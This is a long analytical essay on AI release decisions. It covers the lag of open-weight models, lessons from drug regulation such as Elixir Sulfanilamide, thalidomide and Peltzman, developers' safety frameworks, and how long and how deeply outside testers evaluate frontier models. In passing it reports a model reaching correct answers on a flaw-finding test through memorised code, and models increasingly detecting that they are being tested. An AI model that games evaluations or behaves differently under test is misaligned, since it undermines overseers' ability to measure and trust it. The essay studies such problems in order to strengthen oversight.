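Most people cannot run the largest open-weight models at home. GLM-5.3 has the same design as GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). Even at one byte per parameter, the weights are about 750 gigabytes, dozens of times the memory of an ordinary laptop. A user can rent computers or pay a company to run the model, but both options cost money and leave records. Smaller versions such as GLM-5.3-Flash reduce the hardware obstacle, and the access effect will reduce it further.

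Benchmark scores can also overstate skill. When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source software, memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular reviewed. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) explains that the memorised code gave an early clue in some runs and only supported a finding the model had already made in others. A model that remembers a program's original code can spot what the testers changed, but this doesn't help it find flaws in a company's private software. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so memorisation may inflate the scores of both open and closed models without changing the lag between them much.

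The same lag in months can also correspond to different gaps in ability, depending on how fast the leading models are improving. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a four-month lag means the leaders can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long. If it doubles every eight months, the leaders can handle tasks only about 1.4 times as long. A shorter lag therefore doesn't necessarily mean that open-weight models are closer to the leaders in ability.

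These figures cover computer attacks and, in a few cases, general capability. We can't use them to estimate how quickly the ability to do biological harm spreads, because someone who downloads a model still has to learn the laboratory work.

Finally, testers measure the lag from the closed model's release, but its developer has the model before then. If a company uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after release, the company has had those capabilities for seven months by then. If it tests the model during the first three months, it can start warning people before the release.

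## Why do products reach the public before their long-term effects are known?

A company can test a new model while only its own staff use it, but it gives up income for as long as it delays release. Some effects would stay unknown however long it waited, because they appear only when many people use a product for years. Makers of medicines and chemicals faced both problems long before AI companies did.

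### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people have to know about them and be able to change the technology, but that they rarely have both the knowledge and the ability at once. Early in a technology's development, he wrote, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted on the blog Technology Liberation Front, 2018). By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

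Some harms are missed before release partly because trials are too small and too short. If a drug seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of including anyone it harms. If ten million people then take the drug, it will harm about a thousand of them. A two-year trial will also miss any harm that takes ten years to appear. People also find uses that the inventor never planned, as they did with dynamite.

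A technology becomes harder to change once people depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes how groups with an interest in keeping a technology form around it and obstruct control. Governments hesitated to regulate dynamite for this reason. Late control can still work. Sri Lanka banned pesticides that its farmers had used for years, and suicides fell. The difficulty of a late change depends largely on whether users have a good substitute.

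Collingridge's own advice was to prefer decisions that people can correct later over decisions that are right only if a forecast is right.

### Gains now, harms later

Early on, people don't know that a product is harmful, so nobody stops it. But this doesn't explain why companies often release products without finding out what they could have learned beforehand.

Suppose that six months of testing would cost a company $40 million in profit and its customers $20 million in benefits. The product has a 10% chance of containing a defect that would do $1 billion of damage, and the tests would find it. The expected damage is $100 million, well above the combined $60 million cost of the delay, so the company ought to test. But if the company expects to pay only a fifth of any damage, its own expected loss from skipping the tests is $20 million, half the $40 million in profit it would lose by testing.

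Companies often pay only a fraction of the cost of the harm their products cause, because the harm comes late, is hard to trace or falls on people who never bought the product. The market for medicines before 1962 had some of these features. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) quotes a former medical director of a drug company, who told a Senate committee that with good promotion a company could pass off a worthless substance as a breakthrough. "The illusion may not last, but it frequently lasts long enough," he said. He added that by the time doctors learned what the company had known from the start, it had new products to sell.

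The political scientist David Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), adds that patients leave the choice of drug to a doctor, who doesn't pay for it or suffer its side effects, and who relies heavily on the manufacturer for information. Lawsuits and concern for reputation did not correct this. Manufacturers made bolder claims for their drugs and disclosed fewer hazards in Latin America, where regulation was lighter, than in the United States.

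Competition gives companies a stronger reason not to delay a release. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a score for general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 held the top place for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models led the index between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. A company that delays a release by seven weeks for extra tests may therefore miss the whole period in which its model would have been the best available.

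### From the elixir to thalidomide

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The company's chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the product's taste and appearance but not its toxicity, and no law required a toxicity test. "Elixir Sulfanilamide" killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the remaining bottles only because they were mislabeled, since an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this product did not.

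Congress responded in 1938 with a law requiring companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Seidman explains that a company could start selling the drug unless the agency objected within 60 days, a period it could extend to 180. The FDA could not demand evidence that the drug worked. Companies could also supply unapproved drugs to doctors for "investigational" use with almost no supervision.

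Thalidomide reached patients before its effects on pregnancy were known. When an American company applied to sell it as a sedative, Canada and 20 countries in Europe and Africa had already approved it, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the testing inadequate and kept asking for better evidence. While she waited, doctors abroad found that women who took the drug early in pregnancy were having babies with severe deformities. Thousands of children were affected worldwide. In the United States, the company had given over 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 doctors as an experiment, and about 20,000 patients took them. Seidman reports that ten babies whose mothers took these tablets in the first three months of pregnancy were born with deformities. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

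The delay in approving thalidomide may have mattered more than any test, though the story is usually told as a success for testing. An article from the Cato Institute (2024) points out that the FDA had not rejected the drug when news of the birth defects arrived, and might well have approved it. It quotes two drug researchers who believe that even the stricter law of 1962 would not have kept thalidomide off the market. Rats and mice are much less sensitive to this effect than people are, so standard animal tests could easily have missed it. Americans were largely spared because patients in other countries took the drug first. Waiting reveals a product's harms only if other people are already using it, or if researchers spend the time on a test that can detect them.

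The 1962 law, the Kefauver-Harris amendments, removed the time limit, so that no new drug could go on sale until the FDA had approved it. Companies now needed the agency's permission and the patients' consent before testing a drug on people. They also had to prove with well-controlled studies that the drug did what they claimed. This last requirement came from Senator Estes Kefauver's hearings on overpriced and useless drugs, which had begun in 1959. It had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative, but Peltzman doubts that Congress would have passed it without the disaster.

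### What the 1962 law cost

The new rules meant much more work for drug companies. Parke-Davis had submitted 27 pages to market one drug in 1938 and 430 pages for another in 1958. Seidman reports that its 1968 application for an anaesthetic ran to about 72,000 pages.

Peltzman tried to measure what patients lost. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula never sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how much of the fall was due to the law, he built a statistical model of drug introductions before 1962, based mainly on the size of the drug market and the number of formulas already on sale. The model predicted that companies would have introduced about 41 a year in the later period if the law had not changed.

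Peltzman then used the demand for new drugs before and after the law to estimate what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients. He put the loss at $300–400 million a year, plus $50 million from weaker price competition. He weighed this against the money that patients no longer wasted on ineffective drugs. Even on pessimistic assumptions, this saving was only $100–150 million, and he thought it should be cut by more than half. The net effect was like a tax of 5 to 10% on all drug purchases. The magazine Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) described the $300–400 million as the cost of preventable sickness and death, but Peltzman derived it from what people would pay for drugs, not from medical records.

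The fall in new drugs is hard to dismiss. The model uses only 15 years of data, but a comparison with Britain supports the same conclusion. In 1960–61, 13% more new drugs went on sale in the United States than in Britain, regardless of who made them. In 1966–71, only about half as many went on sale in the United States as in Britain.

Peltzman's claim that little money had gone on useless drugs is much weaker. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on the paper in the same journal, but the strongest evidence against the claim came from the review of older drugs required by the 1962 law. The FDA judged about one-third of the new drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 to be ineffective. Peltzman's estimate of waste covered only new chemical entities, which made up about an eighth of the new products before 1962. It left out the rest, on which patients were probably wasting the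 most money. Most of these were combinations of existing drugs, and he acknowledged that the American Medical Association's experts were very critical of them.

Peltzman's method also assumes that doctors find out fairly quickly whether a drug works. If they do, demand for a useless drug should fall within a few years, and he found little overall decline. But Seidman notes that doctors generally learn little from experience without large controlled experiments, so steady sales may only mean that doctors hadn't noticed which drugs were useless. Peltzman had a partial answer, since 16 drugs that the experts doubted lost about 13% of their market share each year.

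The estimate leaves out safety. In separate work, Peltzman weighed occasional disasters like thalidomide against delays to major new treatments. He concluded that the comparison made the law look worse, but Seidman considers it highly speculative. Delay can do great harm when a product would prevent deaths that are already happening. *Peltzman Revisited*, a recent paper, finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits.

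The 1962 law very probably reduced the number of new drugs by a lot, and nobody has settled whether that was worth it. Most of the debate is about requiring proof that drugs work, and much less of it is about the burden of a basic check for poison, which is what the victims of 1937 needed.

### Chemicals that stayed on sale

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 allowed some 62,000 industrial chemicals already in use in the United States to stay on sale without new tests. Companies had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical, but they did not have to test its safety. The EPA could order tests, but it usually had to show beforehand that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which is difficult without test results. In 1991 a federal court overturned most of the agency's ban on asbestos, one of the best-documented hazards in industry. Congress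 did not require a systematic review of existing chemicals until 2016.

The 1976 law in effect wrote Collingridge's dilemma into the rules, because the government needed evidence of harm before it could collect evidence of harm. The 1962 drug law was stricter because, according to the FDA, it required the agency to review the effectiveness of drugs approved since 1938. But after many disputes with manufacturers, the agency had finished only 98% of that work by 1984. A company that needs approval before it can sell a product has good reason to produce evidence quickly, while a company already selling its product earns money for every month the review continues.

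### A trial overtaken by newer models

Drug regulators could still use evidence that arrived late, because the drug did not change. Thalidomide was the same molecule in 1962 as in 1957. AI researchers lack this advantage because models change so quickly that a careful study may be out of date by the time it is published.

A good example is the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which found no clear difference in how many novices finished the main tasks with and without AI. The dates and scores of new models come from Epoch AI.

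| Date | Event | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June 2025 | Trial begins | |
| 7 August | GPT-5 takes the lead and joins the trial | 150.0 |
| 22 August | Trial ends | |
| 7 October | GPT-5 Pro | 150.5 |
| 18 November | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.4 |
| 11 December | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro | 153.8 and 154.7 |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.6 and 155.9 |
| 18 February | Hong and colleagues publish | |

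Six models set a new record in the 180 days between the end of the trial and its publication. That count slightly overstates the change, because two pairs were same-day releases and some of the gains were tiny. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by half a point, far less than the uncertainty in either score. The total rise of almost six points is more informative. For comparison, GPT-5 had been about seven points above Claude Opus 4, one of the best models participants could use when the trial began.

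Faster publication would have helped only a little. If the researchers had published on the day the trial ended, their results would have covered the leading model for another 46 days. Even that overstates the coverage, because GPT-5 was available for only the last 12 of the 39 sessions, and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last five. The trial lasted eight weeks, slightly longer than the median model stays in the lead, so the available models changed while participants were still learning to use them.

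Even a flawless study will describe older models if it takes longer to complete than a model remains among the most capable. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

Some results of such a study still apply to later models. If a trial finds that a model gives beginners substantial help with a dangerous task, that finding will probably hold, since later models are usually at least as capable. A finding of no help goes out of date much sooner. Results that don't depend on the model also last longer. The group with only the internet shows how often beginners succeed without AI, and researchers could compare later models with that baseline if they kept the tasks and conditions the same. Similarly, if the main obstacle is getting materials, a better chatbot will not make beginners much more likely to succeed.

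An old result can also apply to models that have only just become available to download. Three weeks before the trial was published, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scores 148.4 on Epoch's index. When the trial began, leading models from the three companies in it scored between 143 and 147. The index measures general ability, so it can't show that Kimi K2.5 was equally good at biology. But the trial was probably a better guide to the models people could download in February 2026 than to the best closed models at that time.

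### The evidence dilemma

The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". AI systems are improving rapidly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

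In describing his dilemma, Collingridge thought early control was easy but that people didn't yet know what to control. Bengio and colleagues add that an early mistake can itself become hard to undo. Drug law gives this worry some support, since the proof-of-efficacy rule has survived Peltzman's criticism and more than sixty years of argument, though its defenders would say it lasted because it works.

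Waiting for evidence is also less useful for AI models than it was for medicines. A government that waited for the trial's results learned about the models of mid-2025 when it had to decide about those of 2026. To avoid the same delay with a new trial, it would have to act on incomplete evidence or get evidence faster than companies replace their models. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often detect that they are being tested.

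### How far the comparison with drugs holds

A company that runs its model on its own computers can correct it far more easily than a drug company can recall tablets. It can block a type of request for every user within hours, or withdraw the model. Releasing a hosted model is therefore a good kind of decision by Collingridge's standard, because the company can change it later. This is the best argument for releasing hosted models with less testing than a drug needs. But a correction affects only future use. It can't return stolen medical records or take back an exploit that an attacker has already written with the model.

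Open-weight models are harder to recall than drugs. A pharmacy can send back unsold tablets, and patients eventually use up the ones they have at home, but copies of a model don't run out. If a developer finds a dangerous ability after publishing the weights, it can release a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it.

The FDA judges a drug for the uses its maker proposes, which are usually few. In 1998, for example, it approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy, under strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women. But people use a general-purpose AI model for homework, tax returns, programming and thousands of other things, and no developer could prove that it works for each of them. Checking for a few severe dangers, such as help with computer attacks or biological weapons, is far more practical. Such a check resembles the safety law of 1938 more than the efficacy law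 of 1962, so Peltzman's figures for the 1962 law are a poor guide to its cost.

AI models also differ from drugs in whom they can harm. Peltzman argued that the market already punished sellers of ineffective drugs, because buyers gradually stopped buying them. That cannot work when a product harms someone other than the buyer. A criminal who successfully uses an AI model to break into a hospital has no reason to stop buying it, and the patients had no say in whether he bought it.

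Perhaps the most important difference is how long the relevant facts take to appear. Nobody can speed up a pregnancy to see whether a drug harms the child. A model's abilities are largely in place when its training ends, and testers can run many copies of it at once. GPT-6 Astra typically took less than two days to break into AISI's hardest simulated network, which AISI had taken five months to build. The social consequences that Collingridge wrote about remain as hard to predict for AI as for any other technology. Before release, a company can find out whether its model can break into a well-defended network, but not how many people will use it to do so.

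## How long are AI models tested before release, and by whom?

Before releasing a frontier model, the developer usually tests it for dangerous abilities and lets a few outside organisations do the same. In the cases since the start of 2025 where the length of outside testing is public, testers had between three working days and four weeks. The developer then decides for itself what to do about the results.

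### From checkpoint to system card

Testing starts before the model is finished. During training, a developer saves copies of the model called *checkpoints*, and testers often work on one of these instead of the version released to the public. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes two stages of risk assessment inside a company. In the first, staff test whether the model crosses a *capability threshold*, a level of ability the company has defined in advance as dangerous, such as being able to help substantially with making a biological weapon. If it does, the company moves to the second stage, in which it adds safeguards, tests whether they work, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

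A model that refuses dangerous questions may still be able to answer them, so capability testers often use a *helpful-only* version, which answers any request. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company gave such versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to a panel of specialists. The specialists tried their own biological scenarios and rated how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

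Companies do not always test as well as they intend to. In a public log of its policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its 2024 tests omitted basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as asking it to reason step by step. One round of tests also finished three days late. Anthropic then extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

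Outside testers may repeat the developer's tests, check its methods, run their own tests or supply expertise the company lacks. For its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI asked outsiders only to check its methods. OpenAI's staff had fine-tuned a model to be as dangerous as they could, which takes equipment few other organisations have. The reviewers spent several weeks on the methods and results. OpenAI changed its procedure in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

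Finally, the company's leaders decide whether to release the model, to whom and with which safeguards. They publish a *system card*, a report on the model's tests and safeguards that usually summarizes what outsiders found. Because the card normally comes out with the model, most readers learn the results too late to influence the decision.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July, contains four thresholds. Two correspond to the CB-1 level, for help with known chemical and biological weapons, and the higher CB-2 level, for help with novel ones. A model crosses the CB-2 threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. Anthropic compares what the team could do with the model to what it could do using only the AI models of 2023, so the comparison includes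 small gains accumulated across successive models.

The other two thresholds concern AI systems that could plausibly sabotage an organisation that relies on them, and models that could automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as weapons or AI itself. None of the four covers help with cyberattacks, so the policy sets no level of hacking skill at which Anthropic has to add safeguards, though the company still restricted access to Mythos Preview.

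A model that crosses a threshold can still be released. For the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain protections at least as strong as its current ones, which include filters, vetting of users who want exemptions from the filters, and measures against theft of the model. It publishes its overall judgement of risks and benefits in a Risk Report every three to six months, instead of with each model. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also describes how the company reviews models before its own staff use them.

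The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

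Outside reviewers receive the report within a week of the board getting it and have 30 days to comment, so the executives have normally made their decision before the comments arrive. Anthropic hopes that in future these reviews will be finished before the board's review. For now, it guarantees an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

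### What version 3 dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to not training or deploying models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3 of its policy ended that commitment. The policy now separates the steps Anthropic expects to take regardless of other companies from more ambitious steps it recommends to the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic also dropped its fixed lists of the controls that future models would need, and instead asks developers to make a strong argument that the risk is low.

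Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. This argument has some force because other developers soon catch up with the leading models, so a long pause by one company might delay a dangerous capability by only a few months.

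But every leading company can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none will stop. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it describes had not yet arisen when it changed the policy. The old commitment mattered most in that situation, because when its rivals are equally careful, a company gives up little by promising to stop.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by the person who led the policy's rewrite, says it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression. The impression was reasonable, because Anthropic's summary of its 2024 policy refers to a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

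Anthropic's two remaining commitments to delay apply only to models past the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong safety case or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own measures are as good. Neither commitment applies when a competitor without strong safety measures is close behind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. It also says it will often lack the information about competitors that these commitments depend on.

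Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has since postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model from November 2026 by at least six weeks to improve security and safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident had prompted the decision. This is evidence that a company may voluntarily accept a costly delay, but weaker evidence about what Anthropic would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

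### Has a model crossed the line?

A threshold can connect tests to decisions only if people can tell when a model has crossed it. Anthropic has had particular trouble with its threshold for automated AI research. A company reaches this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly explains a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to using nine times as much computing power, a year at double the pace would be equivalent to using 81 times as much.

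In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but said the judgement was more subjective than it would have liked. It revised the definition in April and July. The July revision clarifies that the threshold is not met if AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help.

METR later examined the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, with access to a private version of the Risk Report and a lot of other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The review came out on 5 November, almost four months after the date it covers.

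Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as saying it based this on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on its current ones. The day before it told investors, Anthropic had reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. As recently as 2 November, it had told investors only that it might be approaching the threshold, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*.

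The statements can all be true, because one is about a single model and the others are about where the company is heading. But no test result settled the question, and the company made the judgement itself, though it would have to act on the answer. The weapons thresholds are somewhat easier to test, since researchers can at least compare people who use a model with people who don't.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

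OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, ties test results to decisions more directly. The April 2025 version sets two levels of dangerous ability in each of several fields, including biology and cybersecurity. If a model reaches "High", the level OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent in biology, the company must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model that could open up entirely new routes to severe harm is rated "Critical", and the safeguards must be in place while OpenAI is still developing it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

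This framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. So by 2026 neither company was committed to holding back a dangerous model whatever its rivals did.

### The record of testing times

The table below is based on *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen that collects statements from system cards and evaluators' reports. Miclchen used Claude to gather the entries and checked only some of them, so some figures may be wrong. *Red-teamers* are people who try to make a model misbehave.

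| Model and release date | Outside testers | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Individual experts | Recruitment began in August 2022; length of access not stated |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Red-teamers | Access began about ten weeks before release |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work took one week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint |
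| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | First access four weeks before release; three weeks of testing |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Access 7 days before release; less than a week of testing |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
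| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These entries measure different things. Some count the days testers had access, and others count the time they spent working. The GPT-4 entry gives the date OpenAI began looking for testers, who may have spent only a few days with the model. The two figures for o3 may be the same, since 15 working days make three weeks. Many developers have never published how long their models were tested, so the models in the table may not be typical.

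Comparing testing times for the same tester and developer is safer than comparing across different ones, and it shows no simple trend. METR had a week for GPT-4.5, about three weeks each for o3 and GPT-5, and two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. AISI had less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5, eight days for Opus 4.5 and three working days for Opus 4.6. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that testing fell from seven months in 2023 to three days in 2026.

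Most of these periods are shorter than the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI recommends. The code, from July 2025, describes "at least 20 business days", or four weeks, as appropriate for most risks and test methods. Among the models released since the start of 2025, only GPT-5 had a testing window that long, and METR's testing took three of the four weeks. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, at most six of them working days. AISI had three days with Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of the recommended time.

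Testers don't always need four weeks. They can run an existing set of working tests on a slightly improved model in a few days. AEF-1, a separate standard for evaluators, describes 20 business days as often necessary for "substantially novel systems". Time matters more when testers have to design new tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 twelve days before release. It decided not to give a formal assessment because the experiments it thought necessary would have taken a long time to develop.

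The compilation ends with GPT-5.5. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before the public could use it, but does not mention how long AISI had to test it.

### What outsiders can see

A tester with plenty of time may still learn little if the developer shows them only the model's answers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, which combine access to the model with information about it.

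| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | *Black-box*: testers ask questions and read the answers | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | *Grey-box*: testers can also see some internal values and train the model further on their own data | Substantial | Models that are significantly more capable |
| AL3 | *White-box*: testers can see and change the model's internal workings | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the results |

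Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once every 1,000 attempts. A tester with black-box access who asks 100 times has about a 10% chance of seeing it. A tester with grey-box access can read the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and can often use them to calculate the rate of a short answer directly.

Information about the model helps testers interpret what they see. For example, if they don't know the model's standing instructions, they may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. If they have the developer's own results, they can look for errors or gaps. For one assessment, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement is useful, but it doesn't give an evaluator any results to check.

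OpenAI let some GPT-5 testers turn off the safeguards and let several read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning text it produces before its answer. Charnock and colleagues consider such access an improvement but still classify it as black-box.

Developers have reasons to be cautious. A tester who can see a model's internal values may work out trade secrets from them, and a leaked report on weak safeguards would help attackers. Longer tests need staff to supervise them and can delay a release. The model may also change so much in four weeks that the results no longer apply to the released version. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of the security risk by keeping the model on their own servers or inviting testers to their offices, as companies in other industries do with auditors. This seems plausible for a few trusted testers, though it would not shorten the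 delay.

### Depending on the developer's goodwill

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported complaints from some testers that they now had days with some models, where they used to have weeks. Several testers often had to share one connection with a *rate limit*, a cap on how many requests they could send in a given time. They reached the cap quickly and could not finish large tests before the release, so a week with a low rate limit may allow less testing than two days without one.

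Testing also costs more as models improve. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished flaws. EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. Even a small test with ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million before anyone ran a model on it.

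Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes many of these problems to companies giving outsiders access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side", as he told Axios. A tester who annoys a developer with harsh findings, or asks for a later release date, risks losing access to the next model. Published reports don't show how often this makes testers hold back.

The contracts also give developers some control over what testers publish. OpenAI's outside testers sign confidentiality agreements and need its approval before they publish anything based on an unreleased model. OpenAI says it checks their reports for confidential information and factual accuracy. Several critical evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, have published under this system. OpenAI offers to pay all its testers and says payment never depends on the results. Even so, a right of approval could let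 a company delay or block an unwelcome finding.

METR had better terms for its review of Anthropic's Risk Report. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the review, but METR could tell readers whether anything had been removed and whether the conclusions depended on it. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like that of its employees. Such arrangements make it harder to hide a disagreement between a company and its evaluators, but the company still decides whether to offer them.

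### AISI's lost access

A government institute can also lose pre-release access. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting AISI test it first, although it had let American organisations do so. ITPro reports that this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to the model at release.

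Three weeks later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model from American companies. Neither company answered ITPro's request for confirmation.

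If the report is right, a foreign institute now depends on the US government as well as on the developer. As Politico described it, the request was about who tests first and did not rule out sharing the models later. But outside testers often have only a week, so waiting for another institute to finish could easily use up all the time before release.

AISI kept some access. In December it tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without the usual safeguards, which it almost certainly needed OpenAI's help to get. Missing even a few models still matters, because AISI runs the same simulated attacks on successive models, and American testers who use different tests cannot fill in the missing results.

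## What can a short test miss?

A short test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a simulated network, it can clearly break into networks of that kind. If it fails, the task may be beyond it, or the testers may have given it poor tools, too little computing power or a badly worded instruction. Testers can rarely work out the reason in three working days.

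### Success and failure count differently

A test result is therefore a *lower bound*, meaning that the model can do at least this much and perhaps more. After both Astra models broke into Zero Energy in AISI's hardest test, AISI wrote that their capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared", Engadget reports. Better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could have improved the results, according to Help Net Security. GPT-6 Astra failed all of Irregular's top-tier challenges, which is some evidence that they are too hard for it, but only with the tools and computing that Irregular gave it.

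*Elicitation* means drawing out the most a model can do. In October 2024, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* listed the main methods. Testers can reword the instructions, adjust the model's settings, train it further on similar tasks or get round its safeguards. They can also build *scaffolding*, software that gives a model tools and feeds the results back to it. AISI admitted that it was far from being able to claim that its tests came close to what a well-motivated attacker could get out of a model. It also found that performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so testers can infer little about other areas from a poor result in one.

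A success can also mislead if the model did not really do the task. Testers who tune a model on the same tasks they score it on will overestimate it, so AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring. The answers may also have been in the model's training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned about this kind of contamination and built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two further flaws that the software's maintainers did not know about. The perfect score was another reason to build a new test, because it couldn't show how much harder a test Astra would have passed.

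### How far can the estimate trail?

If a test result is only a minimum, it matters how far below the truth it is likely to be. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) studies this with a mathematical model that places dangerous abilities on a single scale of severity. An AI system has a true level on that scale, y, which the testers can't see. Their estimate is the highest level at which any test detected a dangerous ability. The model assumes that tests never detect an ability the system lacks, so the estimate can be lower than y but not higher.

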